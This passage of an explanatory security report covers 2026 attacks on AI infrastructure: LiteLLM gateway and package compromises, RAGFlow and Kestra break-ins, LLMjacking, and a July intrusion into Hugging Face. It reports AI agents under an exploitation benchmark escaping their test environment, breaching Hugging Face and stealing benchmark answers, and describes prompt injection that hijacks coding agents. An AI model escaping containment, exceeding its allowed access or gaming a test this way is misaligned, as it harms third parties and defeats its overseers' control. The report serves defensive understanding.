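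Microsoft recorded the attacker's program reading the gateway's environment variables, picking out provider keys, the master key, passwords and the database connection string, and sending what it had collected to the attacker's server. This is more direct evidence of credential theft than researchers had for the Ray campaigns, where they mostly showed which credentials attackers could have copied.

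A connection string contains a database's address and often its password. The attacker's program used the gateway's connection string to log in to LiteLLM's PostgreSQL database, which ran as a separate service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The program then copied records of models and virtual keys and sent them out too. Microsoft wrote that these records could include provider keys, but did not publish how many keys the attacker obtained. Copying the records could expose keys that were not among the environment variables, such as those an administrator had added after the gateway started.

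The attacker connected to the database with the correct password from the gateway, a machine that normally connected to it, so the attack needed no flaw in the database. Microsoft recommends closing the database to the internet, which would stop a thief from using the password from elsewhere on the internet. This theft would still have succeeded because the attacker was already on the gateway and could use its connection.

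The attacker also set up the machine for mining and removed other intruders' miners. Microsoft describes this before the database theft, and also found that the attacker had arranged a way to return. If the owner had noticed only the high processor use and deleted the miner, the stolen keys would still have worked and the attacker could have come back.

Microsoft did not show that anyone used the stolen keys. Rebuilding the gateway from scratch would not have disabled them, because the model providers decide whether to accept them. In its notice on the login flaw, LiteLLM tells operators of exposed gateways to replace keys created while the gateway was exposed. This deals with keys an intruder might have issued, but Microsoft's case shows why it is too narrow for a gateway that also had the command flaw. Its owner should also replace older virtual keys, the master key, the database password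 and every provider key, as Horizon3.ai's advice to rotate all stored credentials implies.

### Intercepted keys in RAGFlow and exposed containers in Kestra

Microsoft investigated break-ins at two other kinds of AI system at about the same time.

| System | What Microsoft saw | What Microsoft inferred about entry |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | The gateway starting shells, secrets and database records leaving it, and a miner | Through the exposed gateway (high confidence), probably with the two flaws |
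| RAGFlow | The server contacting an address supplied by the attacker, code running days later, and a change that copied new provider keys | Through the exposed application (high confidence), with an unknown flaw |
| Kestra | Workflows starting shells, the attacker reading other containers' environment variables, and a miner | Through a login bypass, CVE-2026-49869 (high confidence) |

RAGFlow finds relevant passages in a company's documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer questions. Users enter their provider keys in its settings. The attacker altered RAGFlow so that it sent the attacker a copy of each newly entered key, along with the provider and model it was for. The rest of the application kept working, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

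Entering a replacement key, the usual response to a suspected theft, would have given the attacker the new key too. Restarting RAGFlow might not have helped, because the altered code loaded each time it started. The owner would have had to remove the altered code or reinstall RAGFlow from a clean copy before anyone entered new keys.

Microsoft had low confidence about which flaw, if any, let the attacker run code in RAGFlow. Its records showed what the server process did but not which application function ran the code, and several known flaws, including two that allow template injection, could have had the same result. The attacker's test, in which the server contacted an outside address, resembled SSRF. It came several days before the attacker ran code, so an alert on that connection could have given the owner time to act.

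Kestra runs automated workflows, such as nightly data transfers between systems, so after getting past the login, the attacker apparently only had to define a workflow that started a command shell. In its text, Microsoft attributes the entry to the login bypass with high confidence, but in its summary of the three cases it says only that the bypass provides relevant context.

The operator had connected Kestra's container to the control interface of Docker, the software that managed the containers on that machine. This connection lets workflows start other containers, but it also let the attacker request the environment variables of containers unrelated to Kestra. Microsoft says such variables may include cloud keys and database passwords, but does not list what this attacker found. A container normally isolates a program from others on the machine, but access to Docker's controls bypasses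 that isolation, even if the other programs have no flaws.

Microsoft also noticed that several of the attackers' programs had orderly structure, explanatory comments and careful error handling, features often associated with AI-written code. Lumelsky and Elbaz had inferred from similar signs that a language model wrote parts of the Ray malware, but Microsoft drew no conclusion about who or what wrote the programs it examined.

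### Gateways that accept the example key

An attacker needs neither flaw if the operator kept the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide, which gives administrator access. In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan and tested whether they accepted that key. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 294 of them (9.6%) did.

Two mistakes led to that result. On 191 of the gateways, the operator had set no master key, so any key would have worked. On the other 103, the operator had kept the example key from the setup guide. Setting a master key also turns on LiteLLM's login, and before version 1.82.0 a gateway that started without a master key treated every visitor as an administrator. An upgrade can correct that default, but not an operator's choice of a key that anyone can look up. On 9 September the setup guide still contained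 the example key, with a comment that operators should replace it.

The count comes from a single scan and covers only gateways that Shodan could see on the public internet. Wiz's second scan, in August, found more than 85,000 apparent gateways, but most seemed to be honeypots or test systems, so applying the 9.6% rate to that total would not give a reliable estimate of how many companies had left their keys open.

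LiteLLM also lets administrators create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the cloud's instance metadata service. In tests, Wiz used such a route to obtain the credentials of the gateway's cloud role. Requiring a session token does not prevent this, because the administrator can also set the request's headers. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using this method in a real attack.

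BerriAI's response resembles Anyscale's early position on Ray. LiteLLM's security policy treats administrators as trusted and lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key, as "explicitly not in scope". The same policy explains a dispute over CVE-2026-59821, another flaw that let an administrator run code on the gateway. Wiz stressed that the code ran with full control of the gateway's container, while BerriAI rated the flaw only 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker first had to be an administrator. That rating is reasonable for a gateway with a secret master key, but not for the 294 gateways where anyone could be an administrator.

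Flaws in LiteLLM have also let ordinary accounts gain administrator rights. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let a user with the default, limited role become an administrator and run code. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes another, CVE-2026-35029, which let an account with permission only to view settings change them. A company that gives virtual keys or accounts to many people therefore has to consider what would happen if one were stolen.

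Obsidian also showed that a compromised gateway can endanger its users. Because all answers pass through the gateway, the researchers could insert instructions for a coding agent into an answer. In their demonstration, a developer typed a one-word greeting, and the agent's response gave the researchers control of the developer's machine. Replacing the provider keys would not protect developers from this attack while the attacker still controlled the gateway.

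### Decoy servers and an unexplained miner

For *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, Wiz ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and other AI programs, and recorded the attacks on them for 90 days. Attackers used the command flaw to install a miner. They also used CVE-2026-59822, a different login flaw that made LiteLLM's tool connections accept any token. Version 1.84.0 fixed that flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

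Wiz says attackers can combine the command flaw with the Starlette flaw, but does not report seeing this on its honeypots. Some of the honeypots used the example master key, so attackers could have passed the login check there without the Starlette flaw. Wiz also cites outside researchers who have linked the Qilin ransomware group to the combination, but its own observations do not confirm that link.

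Some intruders knew LiteLLM well enough to read the master key from the running gateway's memory, instead of only searching files for passwords. This limits the value of another Microsoft recommendation, to keep provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. A store would have kept the keys out of the variables that the attacker in Microsoft's case copied, but not necessarily out of the gateway's memory.

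Attackers who got in with the example key asked the model behind the gateway to identify itself. Wiz thinks they wanted to know which provider's models they had reached before deciding whether to steal the key, use the model through the gateway or move on. This is plausible, but we can't confirm their intent from the logs.

Attackers also tried prompt injection on honeypots running other AI programs, sending text meant to make an agent run a command with its own tools. Some succeeded and installed miners. Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts and published only a reconstruction, so the study cannot show which wordings worked or how often agents refused.

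Wiz does not report how many honeypots it ran, how many attacks they received or how many break-ins succeeded, so its study cannot show how common any of these methods is. Honeypots also mainly attract attackers who scan the internet for easy targets. The study is better evidence of these attackers' methods than of the risk to an average company. Wiz sells products that detect such attacks, which may affect what it emphasises.

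*When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, by the British security company Darktrace, describes an incident on a real customer's machine. On 12 June 2026, Darktrace noticed a machine on AWS named "LiteLLM-Proxy" contacting a cryptocurrency mining pool. The machine had a cloud role with access to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using hosted models. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the machine was soon offline.

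Darktrace could see network traffic but had no logs from the machine. The machine's SSH login service was open to the internet, and outside addresses had made many brief connections to it, which suggested that someone was guessing passwords. Darktrace could not confirm that any guess had succeeded. It then saw the machine download 3.42 megabytes from a server that appeared to host mining software, and contact the mining pool a few minutes later. Darktrace found no evidence that the attacker had used a known LiteLLM flaw.

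The server that supplied this download also appears in Wiz's list of addresses from the attacks on its LiteLLM honeypots. The same attacker may have been responsible for both, and so may have entered the customer's machine through LiteLLM rather than SSH. The match does not prove this, because attackers can share a download server or use one for several methods of entry.

On 13 June, a different user account in the same AWS environment tried to list and run Bedrock models and to create a new user. The Bedrock attempts failed. They used a long-term access key from an unusual location, which suggested the key was stolen, but Darktrace could not connect them to the miner. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) quotes Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust, who thought the intrusion followed an old pattern and the gateway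 mattered only for the damage it made possible. That seems right for this case, because the miner needed only a processor, but the machine it ran on had a role that could also use paid models.

### Selling access to other people's models

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's paid model access without permission. Thieves can run their own work with a stolen key or sell the access cheaply, and the provider bills the key's owner either way.

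Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, documented an organised trade in such access, which they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. According to Techzine, the operation involved three connected parties, which searched for exposed AI services, checked that the access worked and sold it. Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, but these came from several attackers, including a separate group looking for MCP servers, so the number does not measure the size of this operation.

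OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a later study in which researchers left an MCP server open between May and July 2026 and tracked how stolen credentials were used. About 1,000 sources reached the server and 24 exploited it, 19 of them in search of credentials. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials on a live AWS account, and in two cases tried to run models on Bedrock. At least some thieves therefore take cloud credentials to get at models, though three credentials are too few to show what most thieves do.

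Reliable figures for the money lost are scarce. The most widely quoted estimate is from Sysdig, which said in 2024 that LLMjacking could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig based this worst case on a model's price and an account's maximum usage, not on a victim's bill. Prices, models and usage limits have changed since then, so the estimate is a poor guide to losses in 2026. Counts of attack sessions don't measure losses either, because attacks on honeypots cost customers nothing.

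How much a company could lose depends on which key the thief has. Suppose Larkfield limits the law firm's virtual key to $300 of model use a month, while its own account with a model provider allows $20,000. A thief with the virtual key can spend at most $300 a month, and the requests appear in Larkfield's gateway logs. A thief with the provider key can spend up to $20,000 without going through the gateway, so Larkfield would see the loss only in the provider's usage records or on its bill. A thief with the master key could issue a new virtual key with no limit. Larkfield could cancel that key in the gateway, but if the thief had also read the provider key, Larkfield would have to revoke the provider key with the provider as well.

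## The poisoned LiteLLM packages of 2026

In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM under its own name on PyPI, the Python package registry. Victims downloaded and ran the code themselves, so the attack could work even if a victim's server had no flaw and accepted no connections from the internet. The attacker whom Microsoft tracked, by contrast, had to break into a running LiteLLM gateway.

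### How a package reaches a server

Developers usually install LiteLLM with pip, a program that downloads packages from PyPI and copies their files into the folder where Python looks for libraries. Pip also installs every package that the chosen one depends on, so a company can end up with LiteLLM without asking for it, for example by installing an agent framework that depends on it. Automated build systems often repeat the installation each time they test a program or build a container image. Unless the instructions specify a version, pip normally installs the newest one.

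A program that loads a package runs the package's code with the program's own permissions. Python also reads start-up files whenever any Python program starts. If a package includes one, its author's code runs even if no program ever loads the package. Installing or updating a package therefore amounts to letting its author run code on the machine.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names similar to those of well-known packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A careful developer may notice a misspelt name, but the malicious LiteLLM releases had the correct name and came from the correct account, so users had little to alert them.

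### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many companies run it automatically in their build systems, where it can often read the same credentials as the rest of the build. Aqua also publishes a Trivy "action", a ready-made step that developers can add to automated jobs on GitHub.

eSecurity Planet's *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) cites research by the security company Flare, which found that TeamPCP stole a service account token in February through a misconfigured job in Trivy's GitHub project. Trivy's maintainers replaced credentials afterwards, but not all at once, so the group kept its access, according to Briefly's *From Trivy to Broad OSS Compromise*. On 19 March it published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. It also redirected 76 of the action's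 77 version tags to malicious code, by the count in NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). A tag is a label that a project's owner can move. A company that had asked for an older version of the action by its tag therefore received the attackers' code too.

Malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI five days after LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy. The evidence for some links between the two events is stronger than for others.

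| Link in the chain | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP stole a Trivy token in February | Flare's research | Reported |
| TeamPCP altered Trivy on 19 March | The malicious release and moved tags | Established, though the group's identity is an attribution |
| LiteLLM's build system ran the altered Trivy | Outside investigators' work and LiteLLM's own belief | Probable |
| The altered Trivy took LiteLLM's publishing token | PyPI's report | Partly inferred |
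| Attackers used the token to upload malicious versions on 24 March | The uploads, which bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process | Uploads established, use of that token partly inferred |

PyPI states as fact that a Trivy dependency exposed the token, but does not explain how it established this. In LiteLLM's notice, last revised on 30 March, Dholakia and Jaffer wrote that they believed the compromise came through Trivy, and that a maintainer's PyPI account might have been compromised. On the day of the attack, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had called the Trivy link likely. The internet company Akamai (2026) wrote that the credentials were "reported" to have come from LiteLLM's build system. Akamai also found that the LiteLLM releases carried the same credential-stealing program as the altered Trivy, which supports the link but does not show how the token left LiteLLM.

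The attack more likely reached LiteLLM through the malicious Trivy release than through the altered GitHub action. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting the Trivy attack to LiteLLM's jobs on CircleCI, a build service separate from GitHub's. Those jobs would more naturally have run the Trivy scanner itself than a step written for GitHub.

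In the earlier cases, attackers usually ran code first and then looked for credentials, but TeamPCP started with a stolen Trivy token. The token let the group run code in many companies' build systems, and that code apparently found LiteLLM's publishing token. LiteLLM's releases then ran code on a new set of machines and collected their credentials. PyPI warned that attackers can repeat this cycle as long as it yields publishing credentials. On 27 March the group released malicious versions of a package from Telnyx, a communications company. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places both packages in one campaign, which had also reached npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and KICS, another security scanner.

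### What the March releases did

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to the security company Integrity360 (2026). Version 1.82.7 had the malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway program, so a developer who used only the library for calling models might not have run it. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file that ran the code whenever Python started.

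The code searched for login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and anything in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address resembling LiteLLM's. The attackers did not have to know beforehand which machines were valuable, because the same program searched every machine it ran on.

A mistake by the attackers helped reveal the attack. On one machine at the research company FutureSearch, the start-up file launched new Python processes, each of which ran the file again, until the machine crashed. FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, according to Integrity360, and then reported the release to PyPI. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and the owner's account closed it as "not planned".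 FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account as well.

Dholakia and Jaffer wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes, from the first upload until it blocked further downloads. This is much more credible, because 40 minutes after the first upload was 11:19, before FutureSearch had noticed anything. Operators who checked only for installations from the first 40 minutes could have missed an infected machine. LiteLLM's advice on who might be affected was safer, since it covered all installations up to 16:00.

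### Downloads, victims and arrests

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious March versions. Based on LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installations a week, it estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were not pinned to a fixed version. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people install LiteLLM at a constant rate throughout the week.

The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of compromised machines. One build system may download the same version dozens of times in an hour, each time into a temporary container. Other downloads go to mirrors, which keep copies of PyPI's packages, or to researchers who never run them in normal use. But a company can download a package once, build it into a container image and start that image on a hundred servers. A count of affected organisations would be more useful, but it would still not show which credentials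 the attackers obtained.

Estimates of the harm vary. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* (2026) described terabytes of leaked data. ThreatCluster's *TeamPCP Hackers Arrested for Major Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), a summary of press reports, gives lower figures for all of TeamPCP's attacks combined, with more than 1,000 organisations, more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. The LiteLLM attack cannot have had more victims than the whole campaign, so the reports must be counting different things. The larger number may include organisations whose credentials could have been stolen but were not. The best-documented victims are the software projects, because anyone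 could examine their altered releases.

Australian police charged two men from Western Australia on 26 August, and both appeared in court in Perth the next day, according to SOCRadar's *TeamPCP Arrests* (2026). The police began investigating in April and worked with the FBI, which explicitly connected the arrests to TeamPCP. The charges are allegations, and the arrests could not recover credentials the group had already copied or passed on. Akamai had reported in the spring that the ransomware group Vect was announcing a partnership with TeamPCP.

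### Version 1.107.0

After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) reports that they separated the release system from the main source code, stopped using a stored PyPI token, signed their container images and made version tags on the container registry Docker Hub impossible to change. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October its own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

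Like the March attack, this one started with a credential that its owners had failed to replace, but the attacker used a different route. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key for an internal system that ran coding agents. Staff soon removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key, which still worked on 10 October.

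The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM's staff had used a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, rather than one from an account with limited rights. The attacker took this token and used it to run jobs that collected more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, independently found traces of these jobs, and the date matches LiteLLM's account. If LiteLLM had noticed the jobs when they ran, it would have had 11 days to prevent the release.

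The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its source code from a different project but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction. Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, so keeping it might only have forced the attacker to make another noticeable change.

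LiteLLM first gave a different explanation. According to Park's summary, based on the company's notice of 21 October, the attacker found a developer's token in the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server. Jensen and Wang replaced that account two days later and warned that some of the earlier updates had been wrong.

| Where the malicious version was available | Time on 21 October (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
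| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |

In March, LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its developers had fixed the version of each package in it. In October, the attacker's release also replaced the container images labelled "latest" and "main-stable", so an operator who used either label could receive the malicious version by starting a new server. Making version tags unchangeable did not prevent this, because a label such as "latest" has to point to a new image with each release.

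The malicious code again ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) lists a wider range of targets than in March, including passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI tools and the provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database. The malware also requested the machine's temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service. Requiring a session token would not have stopped it, because it ran on the machine itself. A second component contacted the attacker every hour for more code to run. Deleting only LiteLLM might therefore have left the attacker with access, and running pip to install a clean version could restart the malware, because pip is a Python program. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files first and then replace every secret the machine could reach.

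Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. That is 59% fewer than in March, although the release was on PyPI for only about a third less time. More users may have pinned their versions after March, but the two counts come from different organisations, and the attacks took place at different times of day. Wiz also found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use. This is better evidence of real victims than the download count, though it does not show how many there were. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release, and the attacker remained unidentified. The alleged TeamPCP members had been arrested eight weeks earlier.

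### Which defences would have worked

Four defences apply specifically to software packages.

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing an exact, older version | Would have protected users | Would have protected users |
| Waiting a day before installing a new release | Would have protected users | Would have protected users, if they also waited for container images |
| Checking signed provenance | Could have revealed the direct upload if LiteLLM had already used it | Would not have helped |
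| Publishing without a stored token | Would probably have blocked the route | Was already in use and did not help |

Pinning a version means naming the exact release to install. Operators can do this for a whole program with a lock file, which lists every package and a hash of each one. Pip then refuses any file whose hash differs. PyPI notes that a list of version numbers alone is not enough for this purpose, because it contains no hashes. Pinning protected anyone who had chosen an earlier LiteLLM version before each attack. It would not have protected an operator who updated during an attack and recorded the hash of the malicious release.

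LiteLLM itself might have avoided the March attack by pinning Trivy. Pinning to a version tag would not have protected users of Trivy's GitHub action, because the attackers moved the tags. PyPI therefore recommends pinning to a commit hash, which always refers to the same state of the source code.

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as an example. One day would have been more than enough in both cases, because PyPI had blocked each malicious release within three hours. But it only works if somebody else finds the problem in time. FutureSearch installed the March release early, and its machine crashed. If everyone had waited, detection would have depended more on researchers who scan new packages, and a program that was harder to notice than the one in version 1.82.8 might have remained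 undetected until after the waiting period.

A waiting period also delays security fixes. Attackers probed an LMDeploy decoy less than 13 hours after a flaw in LMDeploy became public, so three days is a long time to leave a known flaw open. Some update tools skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, and PyPI presents this as a way to combine waiting periods with prompt fixes. In late October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that would provide fixes for the most severe flaws before releasing them publicly, arguing that AI agents can help attackers turn a published fix into an attack before users upgrade. This may help customers with access to the registry, but everyone else still gets the fixes at the same time as the attackers, and a waiting period would delay them further.

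Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of which system built a package. In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release system and uploaded their files directly. If LiteLLM had been publishing such records by then, a release without one would have looked suspicious to anyone who checked. The malicious October version would have passed the same check, because it came from the official release system with a valid signature.

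Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed more. Singh found that the October release contained files that were not in LiteLLM's public code and did not match the version it was supposed to come from. The source code on GitHub was also clean in March, and people who installed LiteLLM from there were safe. Comparing the two would be a weaker defence against another attack like October's, because an attacker with the owner's GitHub token could also change the public code.

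PyPI's Trusted Publishing lets a project publish without a stored token. The project specifies which automated job may release its package, and PyPI gives that job a short-lived credential each time it runs. A malicious scanner would have had no permanent token to copy, so this would probably have blocked the March route. It might still have failed if Trivy had run inside the publishing job, where malicious code could have used the short-lived credential at once. In October, the attacker controlled the job that PyPI trusted and so did not need to steal a publishing credential. Cancelling the master key in May would have closed the route the attacker took, and a GitHub token limited to the agents' own work would have made it much harder to get from the agent system to the release system.

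Pinning and waiting are the only measures that an operator such as Larkfield fully controls. It would have to apply both measures to its container images, its Python packages and the tools in its build system, including its security scanners.

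## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, attackers used hostile datasets to get into Hugging Face's production systems. Within three days they had also reached its cloud accounts, private network and source code. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to a model and dataset hub, and the hub's workers will open it. The hub therefore has less choice about whom it trusts than the people who installed the malicious LiteLLM releases, who ran hostile code because they trusted the package's name.

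The attackers were AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. No person directed their individual steps. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards turned off, when the agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face to find the answers instead of solving the tasks.

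Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and published a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, and Fortune (2026) dates OpenAI's 37-page technical report to 26 August. Hugging Face's evidence was its own system logs and some logs it recovered from the agents, while OpenAI could examine its test runs.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary of its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about the last two and a half days of that period. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions (44%) on 11 July, when the agents first got in. Most of the actions failed, so the total is a better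 measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage.

### Secrets from a dataset preview

On 10 July an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. The tokens were still valid and had write access, so the agents could publish datasets through other people's accounts. This probably saved them little more than the trouble of opening an account. But because the dataset was public and on its own site, Hugging Face could have found and cancelled the tokens first.

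Hugging Face shows visitors a preview of many datasets. To prepare one, a worker reads the dataset's configuration, which specifies where the data is and how to read it, and then loads some of the rows. Hugging Face restricted the web addresses a dataset could refer to. According to Elastic, a security monitoring vendor, this restriction blocked the agents' early attempts to make a worker contact the cloud's instance metadata service.

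The restriction did not cover files on the worker. HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers, lets one file refer to data stored in another. The agents published a dataset that referred to the worker's files, and the worker returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. The files included environment variables, which held credentials for production systems.

According to OpenAI's timeline, this first theft happened at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Within half an hour, the agents were sharing working credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud storage. As in the attacks on MLflow, they had not yet run a command on the victim's system.

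A second flaw in the same loader let the agents run commands. The loader treated some text in a dataset's configuration as a Jinja2 template and executed it without restrictions, much as SGLang had done with chat templates in model files. The first command ran at 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the first theft. The agents then repeated the attack on other workers. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which they ran code.

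Refusing to run the scripts that accompany some datasets would not have stopped either attack, because the agents put one in a reference to a file and the other in a settings field, and the loader had to read both to load a dataset. Hugging Face made a more specific fix by stopping the loader from executing templates in dataset configurations, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's timeline.

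### From one worker to several clusters

The agents got beyond the workers mainly by using credentials they found during the intrusion. The table combines OpenAI's report with the summaries by ZenML and noze.

| Credential | What it opened | Why the agents could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A node's temporary cloud credentials | New service-account tokens, which helped the agents take full control of a node | Pods could reach the instance metadata service |
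| The secret of a tool that manages access to clusters | Administrator rights in connected clusters | Several clusters shared one credential, which a set-up error had given the highest privileges |
| A key to the company's private network (VPN) | Internal systems and a route to the protected source code | The key was in a cluster secret that the agents could read |
| The key of an application that works with source code | Private repositories | The key was in a cluster secret, and the application could also change code |

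According to ZenML, Hugging Face used the version of AWS's metadata service that requires a session token, but that requirement does not stop code already running inside a pod. Hugging Face has since blocked all pods from reaching the metadata service.

Some permissions were narrow enough to contain an intruder. According to OpenAI, one agent used a node's credentials to read information about that node and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider lists and for secrets. Misuse of the credential shared between clusters did much more damage. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used it to list about 54 clusters and other destinations. ZenML attributes the long list to a flaw in the access tool's configuration, which gave a single short-lived client the full catalogue of clusters. Hugging Face now gives each cluster its own credential.

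OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Elsewhere, the same report describes the result more narrowly, as administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a pod with control of its host machine in another. According to noze, the shared credential gave the agents control of several clusters at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command. The two companies may be using different end points. Neither interval includes the eleven and a half hours before the first command, when the agents already had production credentials.

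Hugging Face also restricted access to its source code by network, so that a stolen code key would not be enough from an unfamiliar address. But the agents had found both a code key and a VPN key in the same cluster's secrets. They used the VPN key to enrol an outside machine that they controlled, which made them appear to be inside the company. They reached 181 devices on the private network, according to noze. Early on 13 July they downloaded four private repositories.

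The application's write access could have made the attack much worse. OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents changed a private repository, proposed merging the change into the main code, and made the automated build system test an outside connection. The change was not merged, released or deployed. If it had been, Hugging Face might have distributed hostile code to its own users, as LiteLLM's release system did with version 1.107.0.

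SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. The sequence of events supports this. The agents used the two loader flaws to gain access to individual workers, then used a misconfigured credential and some readable keys to reach the rest of the company's systems.

Hugging Face called the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human could have exploited them, according to the excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It thought the agents differed from a human attacker in how many paths they could try. When a path failed or Hugging Face blocked it, the agents switched to another, and they often returned to earlier leads. This made a weakness that a human might have overlooked, or found too tedious to test, more likely to matter.

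### What the signing key made possible

The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens, which let them make new tokens. Until then, they had been copying existing credentials, each of which gave only the access its owner had.

A signed token contains its user's identity, permissions and expiry time. The service that receives it verifies the signature and then accepts this information, usually without checking with the issuer that it created the token. Someone who steals the signing key can therefore create a token with any user, permissions and expiry time they choose, and the service will treat it as valid.

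By 09:50 UTC on 12 July, the agents had confirmed that a forged token worked on Hugging Face's internal storage service, according to OpenAI. Later that day, an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another test of cybersecurity skill. The agent did not need the user's password or token, so the user could not have prevented the download by protecting them better.

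Suppose Larkfield, the small hosting company, issues download tokens that each open one customer's file for ten minutes. The short expiry time limits the damage from a stolen token, because the thief can read only that file, for at most ten minutes. It does almost nothing if the thief copies the signing key, which can be used to make new tokens for any customer's file until Larkfield replaces the key.

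Short-lived tokens make it easier to replace a signing key. When a company stops accepting the old key, every token signed with it stops working, including the genuine ones. If genuine tokens last only minutes, users' programs will soon fetch new ones anyway. If they last a year, replacing the key is much more disruptive, and the company may be tempted to put it off.

According to ZenML, Hugging Face's key was for EdDSA, a signature method in which the issuer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a public one. Only the service that issues tokens therefore needs the private key. The agents found it among secrets they could open after breaking into a dataset worker, which has no need to issue tokens for users' files.

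### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's findings on the damage need some care, because several of them apply only to one kind of data or system.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | What Hugging Face did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets that appeared connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym | Any effect on other public models, datasets, packages or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site) |
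| Database of the dataset service | Operational records of users' searches | Changes to the database or copying in bulk |
| Credentials | Cloud, database, VPN, messaging and source-code credentials, and keys for outside services | |
| Source code | Private repositories, with permission to change them | An unauthorised change in released software |

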